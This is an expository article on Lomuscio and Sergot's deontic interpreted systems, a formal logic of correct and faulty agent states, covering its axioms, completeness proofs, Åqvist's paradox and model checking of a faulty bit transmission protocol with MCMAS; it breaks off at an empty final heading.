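# Lomuscio and Sergot's deontic interpreted systems for correct and faulty behaviour by agents

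## Agents, their states, and the division into correct and faulty

Deontic interpreted systems are a formal model of systems with several agents, such as programs, services or vehicles, any of which may depart from its specification. The model divides each agent's possible states into correct and faulty ones. A logic built on the model gives an exact meaning to statements about what holds when a particular agent works correctly, and about what one agent can know if it assumes that another works correctly. The name combines the older ideas of interpreted systems, which computer scientists use to reason about the information available to the parts of a distributed system, and deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission.

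The computer scientists Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot give the main account in *Deontic Interpreted Systems* (Studia Logica, 2003). They start from electronic commerce, security and automatic negotiation, where parties with competing interests program the agents, so it is unrealistic to assume that every agent will follow the agreed protocol, meaning the rules for what each agent does in each situation. Besides proving that the system works when every agent follows the protocol, a designer has to predict which properties survive when some agent breaks it, and test whether a proposed control mechanism restores the properties that fail. Their earlier paper, *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, makes the same case for safety-critical systems, whose behaviour under malfunction matters as much as their normal behaviour.

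The idea dates from September 2000, when Lomuscio and Sergot, both then at Imperial College London, issued the technical report *Investigations in grounded semantics for multi-agent systems specification via deontic logic* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2000). That report already contains the division of states and most of the definitions below. Two papers followed in 2001, *Extending interpreted systems* and *On Multi-agent Systems Specification via Deontic Logic* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2001), the latter for a workshop in Seattle. The 2003 article keeps the definitions and adds an application to a communication protocol with faults.

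### Local states, global states and knowledge

An agent's local state is all the information the agent has about the system at a given moment. Depending on how much detail the modeller wants, it may include a program counter, the values of variables, the facts in a knowledge base, or a history of all these. The environment also has a state, which holds whatever the agents' local states cannot, such as messages in transit. A global state for n agents is a tuple (l_e, l_1, …, l_n), where l_e is the environment's state and l_i is the local state of agent i.

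A system of global states is any non-empty set of such combinations, not necessarily all of them. For example, if a sender can record an acknowledgement only after the receiver has sent one, the modeller leaves out every global state in which the sender has recorded an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent. An interpreted system is a set of global states together with a rule that determines which basic statements, such as "the value of register x is 0", are true in each.

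This way of modelling goes back to Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Halpern, Moses and two colleagues developed it further in a 1995 textbook, *Reasoning about Knowledge*. In the textbook version, a run assigns a global state to each moment in time, and an interpreted system is a set of runs with a rule that determines which basic statements are true. Lomuscio and Sergot drop the runs and keep only the global states, which makes the logic simpler but unable to express "before" or "eventually". The version with runs is still used for faulty systems. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, applies it to agents that must all decide at the same moment even though some may fail, including by faults that corrupt an agent's own local state.

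In these models, agent i knows φ in a global state g, written K_i φ, if φ is true in every global state of the system in which i's local state is the same as in g. Agent i cannot tell these states apart, so it can be sure only of what is true in all of them.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the point with two generals who must attack together and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the plan and it arrives. A's local state would be the same if the enemy had captured the messenger, so A does not know that General B has the plan. If B sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, A knows that B has the plan. But B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, because B's local state would be the same if it had not.

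On this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its local state, whether or not it has worked any of it out. Halpern and Moses accept that other definitions suit other purposes, such as one on which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears in its database. Lomuscio and Sergot want the observer's view. Their example is cryptography, where it matters whether an agent has enough information to decipher a message, even if it has not yet done so. The drawback is that the definition ignores how hard the message would be to decipher.

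### Possible worlds and the demand for grounding

Logicians usually explain words like "necessarily" and "ought" with possible worlds. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, one or more relations that link each world to its alternatives, and a rule saying which basic statements are true at each world. In standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory at the first world holds. "It is obligatory that p" is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and "it is permissible that p" is true if p holds in at least one. Every world must have at least one acceptable world, so p and its negation cannot both be obligatory. A world need not be among its own acceptable worlds, so p can be obligatory but false there, as happens when someone violates an obligation.

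An engineer who uses a Kripke model has difficulty saying what its worlds are. Lomuscio and Sergot object that there is no clear correspondence between a Kripke model and a distributed computing system, and without one a theorem about the logic has little bearing on what the engineer builds. They take up a proposal by Wooldridge (2000), who in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of some concrete computational model. Interpreted systems qualify because their worlds are global states, which are lists of things a programmer can identify. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, describe an interpreted system as essentially a Kripke model "with a more concrete story for each possible world".

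Any set of global states generates a Kripke model with those states as its worlds, so known results about Kripke models still apply. How well the model is grounded in the real system depends on the modelling, though. Lomuscio and Sergot ask for a correspondence between the two that one can find "at least in principle", but someone still has to decide which states the real system has.

### Green and red states

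Let L_i be the set of agent i's local states. The modeller picks a non-empty subset G_i of L_i, called the green states, which are the states that i's specification allows. All other states in L_i are red. The environment has a non-empty set of green states, G_e, chosen in the same way. The formal definition requires the green sets of different agents to be disjoint, so two copies of one program have separate sets of states. An agent may have no red states, in which case the model does not allow for its failure.

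The colour belongs to the local state, so whether an agent is in a green state depends only on that agent. A forbidden action must therefore be recorded in the agent's local state. To represent an agent that sends a message it should not have sent, the modeller adds a red local state that the agent enters by sending it.

Lomuscio and Sergot give a local system crash and a memory violation as typical red states, but the definition does not depend on any particular idea of fault. Red could also mark a failure to satisfy some desirable property, such as rationality in a game player, or simply an unusual condition. They mention but do not pursue colouring whole runs, which would allow a sequence of states to be faulty even if each state in it is fine.

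Two operators use the colours:

- O_i φ is true in a global state g if φ is true in every global state g′ of the system in which agent i's local state is in G_i.
- P_i φ is true in g if φ is true in at least one such g′. It is shorthand for "not O_i not φ".

Neither definition's condition depends on g, so O_i φ is true either in every global state of a system, including those where i is in a red state, or in none. The acceptable worlds here are the same from every global state, whereas standard deontic logic lets them vary from world to world. Lomuscio and Sergot considered letting the green states depend on the agent's current state but found this less appealing for their purpose.

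Agent i has a green local state by definition, but a system may leave out some combinations of local states, and it could leave out every global state in which i is green. O_i φ would then be true for any φ, even a contradiction. Lomuscio and Sergot tacitly assume in their proofs that this does not happen, so a modeller should check for it.

Lomuscio and Sergot read O_i φ as "whenever agent i is functioning correctly", φ is the case. They use the letter O because the operator resembles the obligation operator of standard deontic logic, but they say that it would be inappropriate to read the formula as "it is obligatory for agent i that φ". The reason is fairly clear from the truth condition, which allows φ to be any statement, including one about other agents or the environment, over which i may have no control.

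Rong and Ding's recent logic has an operator closer to obligation. They mark some of the actions available to an agent at each moment as allowed, whereas Lomuscio and Sergot mark states. In Rong and Ding's logic, O_i φ means that agent i ought to see to it that φ, and it is true only if every allowed action of i guarantees φ.

### An example with nine global states

For example, two programs might each be idle, busy or crashed. Each program's specification allows idle and busy, so these are its green states, and crashed is its only red state. We assume all nine combinations are possible and leave the environment aside for now.

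| | Program 2 idle | Program 2 busy | Program 2 crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program 1 idle** | both green | both green | only 1 green |
| **Program 1 busy** | both green | both green | only 1 green |
| **Program 1 crashed** | only 2 green | only 2 green | neither green |

O_1 ranges over the six global states in the top two rows. Program 1 has not crashed in any of them, so O_1 (program 1 has not crashed) is true, even in the bottom row, where program 1 has crashed. O_1 (program 2 has not crashed) is false, because program 2 has crashed in two of the six states, those in the right-hand column. Those two states also make P_1 (program 2 has crashed) true, meaning that program 1 can be working correctly while program 2 is down.

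K_1 ranges over the states in a single row. If program 1 is busy, it cannot tell the three states in the middle row apart, so it knows that it is busy but not whether program 2 has crashed.

These results depend on which combinations of the two programs' states exist. Suppose that program 2 could crash only if program 1 had crashed too. The two upper states in the right-hand column would disappear, and O_1 (program 2 has not crashed) would become true, although program 1's specification does not refer to program 2. Whenever program 1 was idle or busy, it would also know that program 2 had not crashed. O_i φ is true when φ holds in every state of the system in which i works correctly, whether or not i causes φ.

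### Correct states of the whole system

O_1 says nothing about whether the system as a whole is in order. For that Lomuscio and Sergot add an operator O without an index. They choose a set G of correct global states, and O φ is true if φ holds throughout G. They offer three simple ways of choosing G:

- A global state is correct if the environment is in a green state. This suits failures such as a breakdown of the communication channel.
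- A global state is correct if at least one agent is in a green state. This suits systems with redundant components, where the aim is that the system should never be completely down.
- A global state is correct if all agents are in green states. This is the cautious choice, for safety-critical systems.

If a global state counts as correct when at least one agent is green, eight of the nine states in the example are correct. The exception is the state in which both programs have crashed, so O guarantees only that at least one has not. If all agents must be green, only the four states in the upper left are correct, and O guarantees that neither program has crashed. A designer who relies on this stronger guarantee is assuming much more about how the programs behave.

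The condition on the environment can be applied by adding a channel that is either working (green) or down (red). This gives eighteen global states, and the channel is working in nine of them. Both programs are green in eight states, and the channel is down in four of those. The cautious definition counts these four as correct because it covers only the agents. A designer who also wants the channel to work has to impose both conditions, which leaves the other four states.

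Lomuscio and Sergot do not claim that their list is complete. One can define correctness for any group of agents in the same way, and they note that a sensible notion of global correctness may be unrelated to the colours of the local states. For example, if the two programs share a power supply that cannot run both at once, the designer will want to exclude the state in which both are busy, even though each program meets its own specification.

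## What follows when an agent works correctly, and what others can then know

Some formulas with O_i are valid, meaning that they are true in every global state of every deontic interpreted system. Lomuscio and Sergot give a short list of axioms from which one can derive all the valid formulas of this kind and, subject to a condition on one axiom, no others. They call the resulting logic KD45_n^{i-j}, where n is the number of agents and the other symbols are names of axioms.

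### The axioms

In the list below, ¬ means "not" and → means "implies", and i and j may be any two agents or the same one.

- K: O_i(φ → ψ) → (O_i φ → O_i ψ). Suppose that, whenever i works correctly, φ implies ψ. If φ holds whenever i works correctly, then so does ψ.
- D: O_i φ → ¬O_i ¬φ. A statement and its negation cannot both hold whenever i works correctly, so i's specification is consistent.
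- 4: O_i φ → O_i O_i φ. If φ holds whenever i works correctly, then O_i φ itself holds whenever i works correctly.
- 5: P_i φ → O_i P_i φ. If φ can hold while i works correctly, then P_i φ holds whenever i works correctly.
- 5^{i-j}: P_i φ → O_j P_i φ. If φ can hold while i works correctly, then P_i φ holds whenever j works correctly.

The logic also has two rules of inference. One can infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and O_i φ from a proved formula φ. With these rules, K and D alone make up standard deontic logic.

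Lomuscio and Sergot defend axiom 4 with the example of a program variable that must always hold a true-or-false value. It would be odd for a protocol to require this but allow situations in which it was not required. They also give the underlying reason, which is that the set of green states does not depend on the system's current state. So if P_i φ is true in any global state, it is true in every global state, including all those where j is green, as 5^{i-j} requires. Axiom 5 is the case where i and j are the same agent.

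Lomuscio and Sergot also read 5^{i-j} as a weak form of consistency between specifications, meaning that j's protocol cannot forbid a possibility that i's protocol grants. This reading is too strong. In the earlier example with nine global states, P_1 (program 2 has crashed) is true only because the system contains a state in which program 1 works and program 2 has crashed. The axiom then yields O_2 P_1 (program 2 has crashed), although program 2's own specification forbids it to crash.

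Two agents' specifications can conflict, because O_i φ → ¬O_j ¬φ is not valid. Suppose two programs share a lock that only one can hold at a time, and each program's specification requires it to always hold the lock. Either program can meet its specification, but not both at once.

Under these axioms, a string of these operators reduces to its innermost one, so with n agents there are just 2n distinct modalities, an O and a P for each agent. For example, the axioms imply O_i φ → O_j O_i φ. Axiom 4 turns O_i φ into O_i O_i φ, axiom D weakens this to P_i O_i φ, and 5^{i-j} gives O_j P_i O_i φ. Since P_i O_i φ implies O_i φ by the contrapositive of axiom 5, O_j O_i φ follows.

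### Why no further axioms are needed

The completeness proof uses Kripke models. In the model that a system generates, a world g has a link of type i to g′ if agent i is in a green state in g′. This condition does not depend on g, so the links of type i lead from every world to the same set of worlds. Lomuscio and Sergot prove that a relation has this form exactly when it has a purely structural property they call being secondarily universal.

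Standard methods show that any formula the axioms cannot prove is false at some world w of a Kripke model in which every world has a link of each type, the links of each type are transitive, and if a world links to u by type i and to v by type j, then v links to u by type i. This is almost enough for the proof, but the target set for agent i may still differ between regions that no links connect. The truth of a formula at w depends only on the worlds reachable from w, so one can discard the others. Each agent then has one fixed, non-empty target set.

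The last step is to turn these worlds into global states. Each agent, and the environment, has one local state for every world. Agent i's local state is green if the corresponding world is in i's target set, and the new system contains only global states whose components all correspond to the same world. This system has the same links as the model, so the unprovable formula is false in it as well.

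In a system built this way, every agent's local state determines the whole global state, so every agent knows everything. This is not a problem if the language has only O_i, but the construction must be changed for a language with K_i.

### The reduction to g_i, and the condition for axiom D

In 1958 the logician A. R. Anderson reduced standard deontic logic to the logic of necessity by adding what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "deontic constant", a fixed statement that separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones. Lomuscio and Sergot do something similar with one constant per agent. They write □φ if φ is true in all global states of the system, ◇φ if φ is true in at least one, and g_i for the statement that agent i is in a green state. The operators then become abbreviations:

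O_i φ = □(g_i → φ)

P_i φ = ◇(g_i and φ)

The interaction axiom now has a short proof. If ◇(g_i and φ) is true, it is true in every global state, so □◇(g_i and φ) is true. In particular, ◇(g_i and φ) is true in every state where j is green, which gives □(g_j → ◇(g_i and φ)), or O_j P_i φ.

O_i φ does not imply φ, because i may be in a red state now, but O_i φ and the constant g_i together do. So if O_i φ is true and φ is false, i must be in a red state, and a monitor that observes that φ is false can conclude that i is faulty.

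In the reduced form, axiom D amounts to ◇g_i, meaning that i is green in at least one global state. Having a green local state does not guarantee this, because the system may leave out some combinations of local states. Suppose there is one agent, with a green state "up" and a red state "down", and the environment has a single state e. If (e, down) is the only global state, the agent's green state occurs in no global state, so O_1 φ and O_1 ¬φ are both true for any φ, and axiom D fails.

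Such a system could arise in practice if a modeller kept only the states reachable from the start and the agent began in a red state and could never reach a green one. The remedy is to require that each agent be green in at least one global state. The completeness proof still holds, because the systems it constructs meet this requirement.

### Knowledge on the assumption that another agent works

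K_i obeys the usual S5 axioms for knowledge. Anything agent i knows is true, and i knows what it knows and what it does not know. In a deontic interpreted system, i also knows its own colour, because the colour depends only on i's local state. A crashed program knows that it has crashed, in the sense that its local state differs from all its working ones. It may not know another agent's colour.

Lomuscio and Sergot introduce K̂_i^j for reasoning under that kind of uncertainty. K̂_i^j φ is true in a global state g if φ is true in every global state where i's local state is the same as in g and agent j is in a green state. To require φ only where j is green is to require g_j → φ everywhere, so

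K̂_i^j φ = K_i(g_j → φ).

The order of the operators matters a great deal, as the reduced forms show.

| Formula | Reduced form | States in which φ must be true |
|---|---|---|
| K_i φ | K_i φ | all states with i's present local state |
| K̂_i^j φ | K_i(g_j → φ) | all states with i's present local state in which j is green |
| K_i O_j φ | K_i □(g_j → φ) | all states in which j is green |
| O_j K_i φ | □(g_j → K_i φ) | all states that i cannot tell apart from some state in which j is green |

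Suppose program 1 in the nine-state example is busy, and let φ be "program 1 is busy and program 2 has not crashed". K̂_1^2 φ is true, because program 1 knows it is busy, and if program 2 is working, it has not crashed. K_1 φ is false, because program 1 cannot rule out that program 2 has crashed. K_1 O_2 φ is false, because program 2 can be working while program 1 is idle. O_2 K_1 φ is false, because program 1 never knows that program 2 has not crashed.

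K̂_i^j φ is the weakest of the four and follows from each of the others. O_j K_i φ also implies K̂_k^j K_i φ for any agent k, which means that, on the assumption that j works correctly, k knows that i knows φ. This is useful for communication protocols, where one party wants to be sure that another has received something.

An agent can also tell from its own local state whether K̂_i^j φ is true. If K_i(g_j → φ) holds, then so does K_i K_i(g_j → φ), because i knows what it knows. Lomuscio and Sergot consider this important because an agent could make little use of conditional knowledge if it could not tell whether it had that knowledge.

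Conditional knowledge can be false. If program 2 has crashed, K̂_1^2 (program 2 has not crashed) is still true, because the operator covers only states in which program 2 works. Axiom T, that knowledge implies truth, therefore fails for K̂_i^j. However, K̂_i^j φ and g_j together imply φ, so what i conditionally knows can be false only when j is faulty.

Axiom D fails as well. If "false" stands for a contradiction, K̂_i^j false reduces to K_i(g_j → false), which is the same as K_i ¬g_j, meaning that i knows that j is faulty. Program 1 might, for example, have an alarm state that it enters only after program 2 has crashed. Program 2 is not working correctly in any global state compatible with that alarm state, so K̂_1^2 φ is true there for every φ. A designer who relies on a result of this form should check that i does not already know j to be faulty, because otherwise the result may be vacuous.

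### Every agent knows every specification

O_j φ → K_i O_j φ is valid under Lomuscio and Sergot's own truth conditions, although they list it as not valid. If O_j φ is true now, it is true in every global state, including those i cannot tell apart from the present one, so i knows it. In the reduced form, □(g_j → φ) implies □□(g_j → φ), which implies K_i □(g_j → φ) because every agent knows what is true in all states. K_i O_j φ and O_j φ are therefore equivalent.

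As a result, every agent in this logic knows everything that follows from any other agent's working correctly, even if the two have never dealt with each other. It knows what the other agent's protocol guarantees even when it is unsure whether that agent is following it. This is a strong assumption for electronic commerce, where competitors may keep their agents' specifications private.

### Åqvist's paradox and the duty to know

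Combining O with knowledge raises a puzzle that the philosopher Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* has a version about a bank guard called Jones. A robbery is under way, and Jones ought to know that it is. Nobody can know what is false, so if Jones knows that there is a robbery, there is one. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so it seems that there ought to be a robbery.

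Lomuscio and Sergot accept the formula behind the puzzle, O K_i φ → O φ, where O refers to the correct states of the whole system. On their reading, if i has enough information to know φ in every correct state, then φ is true in every correct state. This claim is hard to dispute and does not make robberies obligatory. They agree that the formula is unacceptable as a general principle about what people ought to know, and they leave open whether their framework could capture other senses of "ought to know".

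The reply resolves the paradox but does not give a formula for Jones's duty, since O K_Jones (robbery) would require a robbery in every correct state. A better candidate is O_Jones (robbery → K_Jones robbery), which does not require any robberies. This formula also implies that a guard who works correctly always knows whether there is a robbery. Jones's colour depends only on Jones's local state, so if the same green local state could occur both with and without a robbery, Jones could be green during a robbery and not know about it, which the formula excludes.

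In *Need to Know*, Hulstijn proposes a similar solution for obligations in general. A person in a given role ought to know the answer to a question, such as whether there is a robbery, so the paradox no longer arises. Hulstijn intends the solution for specifying access control policies.

Other solutions change the analysis of knowledge. Hilpinen (2019), in *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems*, treats knowledge as epistemically satisfactory belief, so a duty to know can concern the belief without requiring that its content be true. Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, formalizes this idea in a semantics where the agent must have the belief in the ideal worlds, but its content must be true in the actual world.

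Li also wants the principle that nobody ought to know something false, O K_i φ → φ. If this is added to the ordinary logic, applying it to K_i φ gives O K_i K_i φ → K_i φ. If i knows that it knows φ whenever it knows φ, this simplifies to O K_i φ → K_i φ, so everyone already knows whatever they ought to know. Li's semantics keeps the principle without that consequence. In Lomuscio and Sergot's logic the principle is not valid, because the present state may be an incorrect one where φ is false.

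### Later proof systems

In 2003, K̂_i^j still had no complete set of axioms, because it ranges over the intersection of two relations with different properties and the known techniques dealt with intersections of similar relations. Lomuscio and Sergot expected that the axioms of KD45_n^{i-j} and S5 together would be enough for O_i and K_i alone.

The same year, Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot gave a different kind of proof system in *A tableaux system for Deontic Interpreted Systems*. It covers O_i, K_i and K̂_i^j but has no operators for time. To prove a formula with a tableau, one assumes that it is false at some world and breaks the assumption into simpler parts, each with a label for the world where it holds. A branch closes if it contains a statement and its negation with labels that can stand for the same world. If every branch closes, the formula is valid. They sketch a proof that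 the system is sound and complete. They also describe a search procedure, which they had not yet implemented, that always ends and so can decide whether a given formula is valid.

Their rule for matching labels reflects that O_j leads to the same worlds from every world, and it allows a short proof that agents know all specifications. If O_j φ is true at w but K_i O_j φ is not, then O_j φ is false at some world that i cannot tell apart from w, so φ is false at some world v where j is green. But O_j φ at w requires φ to be true at v, and this contradiction closes the branch.

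Lomuscio and Bożena Woźna added time in *A Complete and Decidable Axiomatisation for Deontic Interpreted Systems*, in the workshop proceedings *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems* (Goble and Meyer 2006). Their language includes CTL, a logic of branching time that can express, for example, that on every possible future course of events φ holds until ψ does. For K̂_i^j they use axioms K, 4 and 5, and they link it to the other operators with K_i φ → K̂_i^j φ and O_j φ → K̂_i^j φ. They also give an algorithm to decide whether a formula can be true in some system. For a formula of length m, it starts from at most 2^(2m) candidate states and repeatedly deletes any state whose requirements the remaining states cannot meet.

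The axioms are incomplete, however, because they do not yield O_j φ → K_i O_j φ. A Kripke model with one agent and two worlds, w and u, which the agent cannot tell apart, shows this. The relations for O_1 and K̂_1^1 link each world only to itself, time never leads from one world to the other, and p is true only at w. All the axioms hold in this model, but at w O_1 p is true and K_1 O_1 p is false. K̂_1^1 p → K_1 K̂_1^1 p, an instance of a law that Lomuscio and Sergot had shown to be valid in 2003, also fails at w. No deontic interpreted system generates this model, so it shows that the axioms cannot prove these formulas, not that the formulas are invalid.

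The gap seems to come from Lomuscio and Woźna's remark that the structures in their proof "share the structural properties of models". The axioms don't force O_j to have the same target worlds throughout such a structure. In the logic of O_i alone, one could discard the regions where the targets differ, but K_i and the temporal operators can lead into them. The decision algorithm relies on the same argument, so its answers may be wrong for formulas that combine O_j with knowledge or time.

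When time is left out, the reduction can be used to avoid the problem. In their earlier paper, Lomuscio and Sergot suggested that axioms for □ and g_i would probably be complete for the logic of O_i, though they had not checked. Those axioms are complete, and the approach extends to knowledge. One takes S5 for □ and for each K_i, adds □φ → K_i φ, ◇g_i and g_i → K_i g_i, and treats O_i and K̂_i^j as abbreviations. The main change to the earlier completeness proof is that agent i's local states become the groups of worlds that i cannot tell apart, while the environment's state records the exact world.

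## A communication protocol with faults, analysed and checked with MCMAS

The laws above hold in every deontic interpreted system, but a designer also needs to know whether a property holds in one particular system, and whether it still holds when a component is faulty. Lomuscio and Sergot test their framework on the bit transmission problem, a standard example from distributed computing. The same example was later used to test MCMAS, a program that checks such properties automatically.

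### The protocol and its key property

A sender S wants to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R, and to know that R has received it. The channel between them may lose messages but never alters them. S sends the bit repeatedly until it receives an acknowledgement, then stops. R stays silent until it receives the bit, and from then on keeps sending acknowledgements.

S has four local states, 0, 1, (0, ack) and (1, ack), which record the bit's value and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. R has three local states, ε if it has not received the bit and 0 or 1 if it has. The environment represents the channel. In each round S, R and the channel act at the same time, and the channel passes messages in both directions, only one, or neither.

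The model includes only the global states that the system can reach. Imperial College London's user manual for the model checker, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, gives a version in which the channel's state records its last action. This version has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations of local states, of which the system can reach 18. It cannot reach any state in which S has an acknowledgement and R lacks the bit.

Let recack mean that S has received an acknowledgement, recbit that R has received the bit, and β that R knows the bit's value, which is short for "K_R (bit = 0) or K_R (bit = 1)". The key property is

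recack → K_S β.

R sends acknowledgements only after it has received the bit, so recack implies recbit. R's local state records the value it received, so recbit implies β. Hence recack → β is true in every global state, and S knows it. S's local state also records the acknowledgement, so S knows recack whenever it is true, and therefore knows β. S also knows which value R has, because S knows its own bit. But R does not know that its acknowledgement arrived, for the same reason as General B in the messenger example.

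The key property concerns what an acknowledgement proves, and does not guarantee that one will arrive. Imperial College London's manual has a separate formula for that, which requires that S eventually knows β on every run. Unlike the key property, this formula is true only under a fairness condition, which excludes runs in which the channel permanently stops working in both directions.

### Missing and false acknowledgements

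The table shows how the key property fares when R, and later a controller C, may be faulty.

| Variant | Red states | recack → K_S β | recack → K̂_S^R β | recack → K̂_S^C β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | none | true | true | no controller |
| Missing acknowledgement | R received the bit and at some point failed to acknowledge it | true | true | no controller |
| False acknowledgement | R at some point sent an acknowledgement before it had the bit | false | true | no controller |
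| False acknowledgement, with a controller that may fail | as above for R; C has let a false acknowledgement through | false | true | true |

In the missing-acknowledgement variant, R may stay silent after it has received the bit, in which case it enters a red state, (0, f) or (1, f). An acknowledgement still proves that R has the bit, so the key property still holds with ordinary knowledge. Lomuscio and Sergot consider this fault the less serious one because it does not compromise communication. However, R might never send an acknowledgement, so even a fair channel no longer guarantees that S will eventually know β.

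In the false-acknowledgement variant, R may send an acknowledgement while it is still in ε, which puts it in the red state (ε, f). Suppose this happens in the first round and the channel passes only R's message. If the bit is 0, S is now in (0, ack) and β is false. S cannot distinguish this global state from any other in which it is in (0, ack), so K_S β is false in all of them, including those where R has the bit. The possibility of a false acknowledgement therefore makes every acknowledgement inconclusive. In this run, S also stops sending, so R never receives the bit.

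The property still holds if S assumes that R works correctly. R in a green state has never sent a false acknowledgement, so O_R (recack → β) is true. By the law O_j φ → K̂_i^j φ, S knows recack → β on the assumption that R is working correctly. S also knows whether it has received an acknowledgement, so recack → K̂_S^R β follows.

### Why the red label must record a past fault

R must stay red after the round in which it breaks the protocol. In the run where S receives a false acknowledgement, R may afterwards stay silent, as the protocol requires of a receiver without the bit. If R had returned to the green state ε, the system would contain a global state where S is in (0, ack), R is green and β is false. K̂_S^R β would then be false whenever S was in (0, ack).

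S's record of the acknowledgement lasts, so the mark of the fault behind it must last too. *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) defines R's red states by what R did "at some point in the past". The assumption behind K̂_S^R therefore covers R's past conduct as well as its present conduct.

A red state need not be permanent, however. For missing acknowledgements, Lomuscio and Sergot let R return to green by sending the acknowledgement. This cannot affect recack → K_S β, which does not depend on the colours, but a green R may now have failed to acknowledge the bit in the past, as long as it has since done so.

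Lomuscio and Sergot (2002), in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, also illustrate error recovery with an agent that does something it should not do. After a false acknowledgement, R can safely turn green once it has received the bit, because β is then true, but not before. If the channel lost the false acknowledgement, S is still sending and the bit can still arrive. If the false acknowledgement reached S before the bit reached R, S has stopped sending, and R cannot make it start again under this protocol.

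### A controller that blocks false acknowledgements

As one remedy, Lomuscio and Sergot add a controller C that monitors the channel and blocks false acknowledgements before they reach S. C has no access to R's local state, so it must infer from the traffic whether R has received the bit. In the 2002 report, R is subject to both kinds of fault in this variant.

With the controller in place, O_C (recack → recbit) and recack → K̂_S^C β are both true, so S can now rely on C instead of R. If C could never fail, recack → K_S β would be true again. If C can fail, then for the same reason as before, its red states must include those in which C has let a false acknowledgement through to S and R still lacks the bit.

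If C can only block acknowledgements and not create them, recack → K̂_S^R β also remains true. Together the two results are equivalent to

recack → K_S ((g_R or g_C) → β).

So S needs only one of the two agents to be working correctly, and need not know which. This improves on the system without a controller, but it depends on modelling faults in R and C as independent. For example, if R and C ran on the same machine, one crash could put both in red states.

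### Model checking with decision diagrams

Lomuscio and Sergot found manual calculations "tedious and prone to error" even for small examples. They first experimented with using an existing model checker for temporal logic to compute the possible runs and a second program to check formulas about knowledge on the result. In 2004, Raimondi and Lomuscio's *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's* gave a single algorithm for checking formulas about time, knowledge and correct behaviour.

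The algorithm first finds all the reachable global states by starting from the initial ones and adding the possible next states until no new ones appear. It then works through the formula from the inside outwards, computing the set of reachable states where each part is true. The formula holds in the system if it is true in every reachable state.

The main difficulty is that the number of global states grows very quickly with the number of agents and variables. To avoid listing them one by one, the algorithm encodes each local state as a string of Boolean variables. For the false-acknowledgement variant, S needs two variables, R three and the channel two, so a set of global states becomes a Boolean function of seven variables.

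An ordered binary decision diagram is a compact way to store such a function. For example, "a and (b or c)" has a truth table with eight rows. The diagram starts at a node for a. If a is false, the result is false, whatever b and c are. If a is true, the next node is for b. If b is true, the result is true, and otherwise it is the value of c. Three nodes replace eight rows. The saving can be very large for functions of many variables, but it depends on the order of the variables.

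To find where O_i φ is true, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It computes X, the set of reachable states where φ is false.
2. It computes Y, the set of reachable states with a link of type i to some state in X.
3. It returns all the reachable states that are not in Y.

Links of type i lead to the same states wherever they start, so Y is either the whole set of reachable states or empty. In effect, the algorithm only has to look for a reachable state in which i is green and φ is false.

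For K̂_i^j φ, Y is the set of reachable states where i has the same local state as in some state in X where j is green. Whether the formula holds can therefore differ from one state to another.

### Early results

Raimondi and Lomuscio ran their program on both faulty receivers and correctly found that recack → K_S β and recack → K̂_S^R β always hold with missing acknowledgements, but only the second always holds with false ones. The protocol they print for the false-acknowledgement variant mistakenly does not allow R to send anything in ε, so the fault could never occur. The 2005 version corrects this.

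Each check took about 0.05 seconds on a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 megabytes of memory. The reported model size of about 4 million is an estimate of the size of the relations between states. It was calculated by multiplying the numbers of local states and actions of S, R and the channel, which gives about 2,000, and squaring the result. The false-acknowledgement variant has at most 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 global states. The test was therefore good evidence that the program gave the right answers, but weak evidence that it could handle large systems.

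The 2005 paper adds a harder example, the dining cryptographers. Several cryptographers want to find out whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

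Raimondi and Lomuscio also consider a version with three cryptographers in which the first may announce the opposite of what the protocol requires. A second cryptographer who has not paid and hears an odd number of "different" announcements then no longer knows that one of the others paid. It does know this on the assumption that the other two work correctly, which calls for a version of K̂ that covers a group of agents. (The formula as printed has the second cryptographer paying, evidently by mistake.)

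The early program scaled poorly on this example. A check took 1.2 seconds with three cryptographers, 649 seconds with seven and 9,644 seconds with eight, where the program failed to find a compact order for the variables. *MCMAS* (2009), by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, reports that after a complete rewrite the program took about one second for ten cryptographers and 2,959 seconds for eighteen, with almost 15 million reachable states. Those tests used only formulas about time and knowledge, so they are not direct evidence of how fast the program checks formulas with O_i.

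### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking is another way to cope with large systems. It searches for a violation of the property only in runs up to a fixed length, typically by translating the search into a problem for a logical constraint solver. If it finds none, one can increase the length and try again. Woźna, Lomuscio and Wojciech Penczek adapted the method to deontic interpreted systems in a paper for the workshop *Logic and Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2004). It would suit the false-acknowledgement fault well, because two runs of one round each are enough to refute recack → K_S β. In both, R sends a false acknowledgement and only that message gets through, but the bit is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. R ends both runs in the same local state, so R does not know the bit, although S has an acknowledgement. The method is less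 suited to showing that a property holds, because a search of short runs cannot in general exclude a violation in a longer one.

### The fault in ISPL

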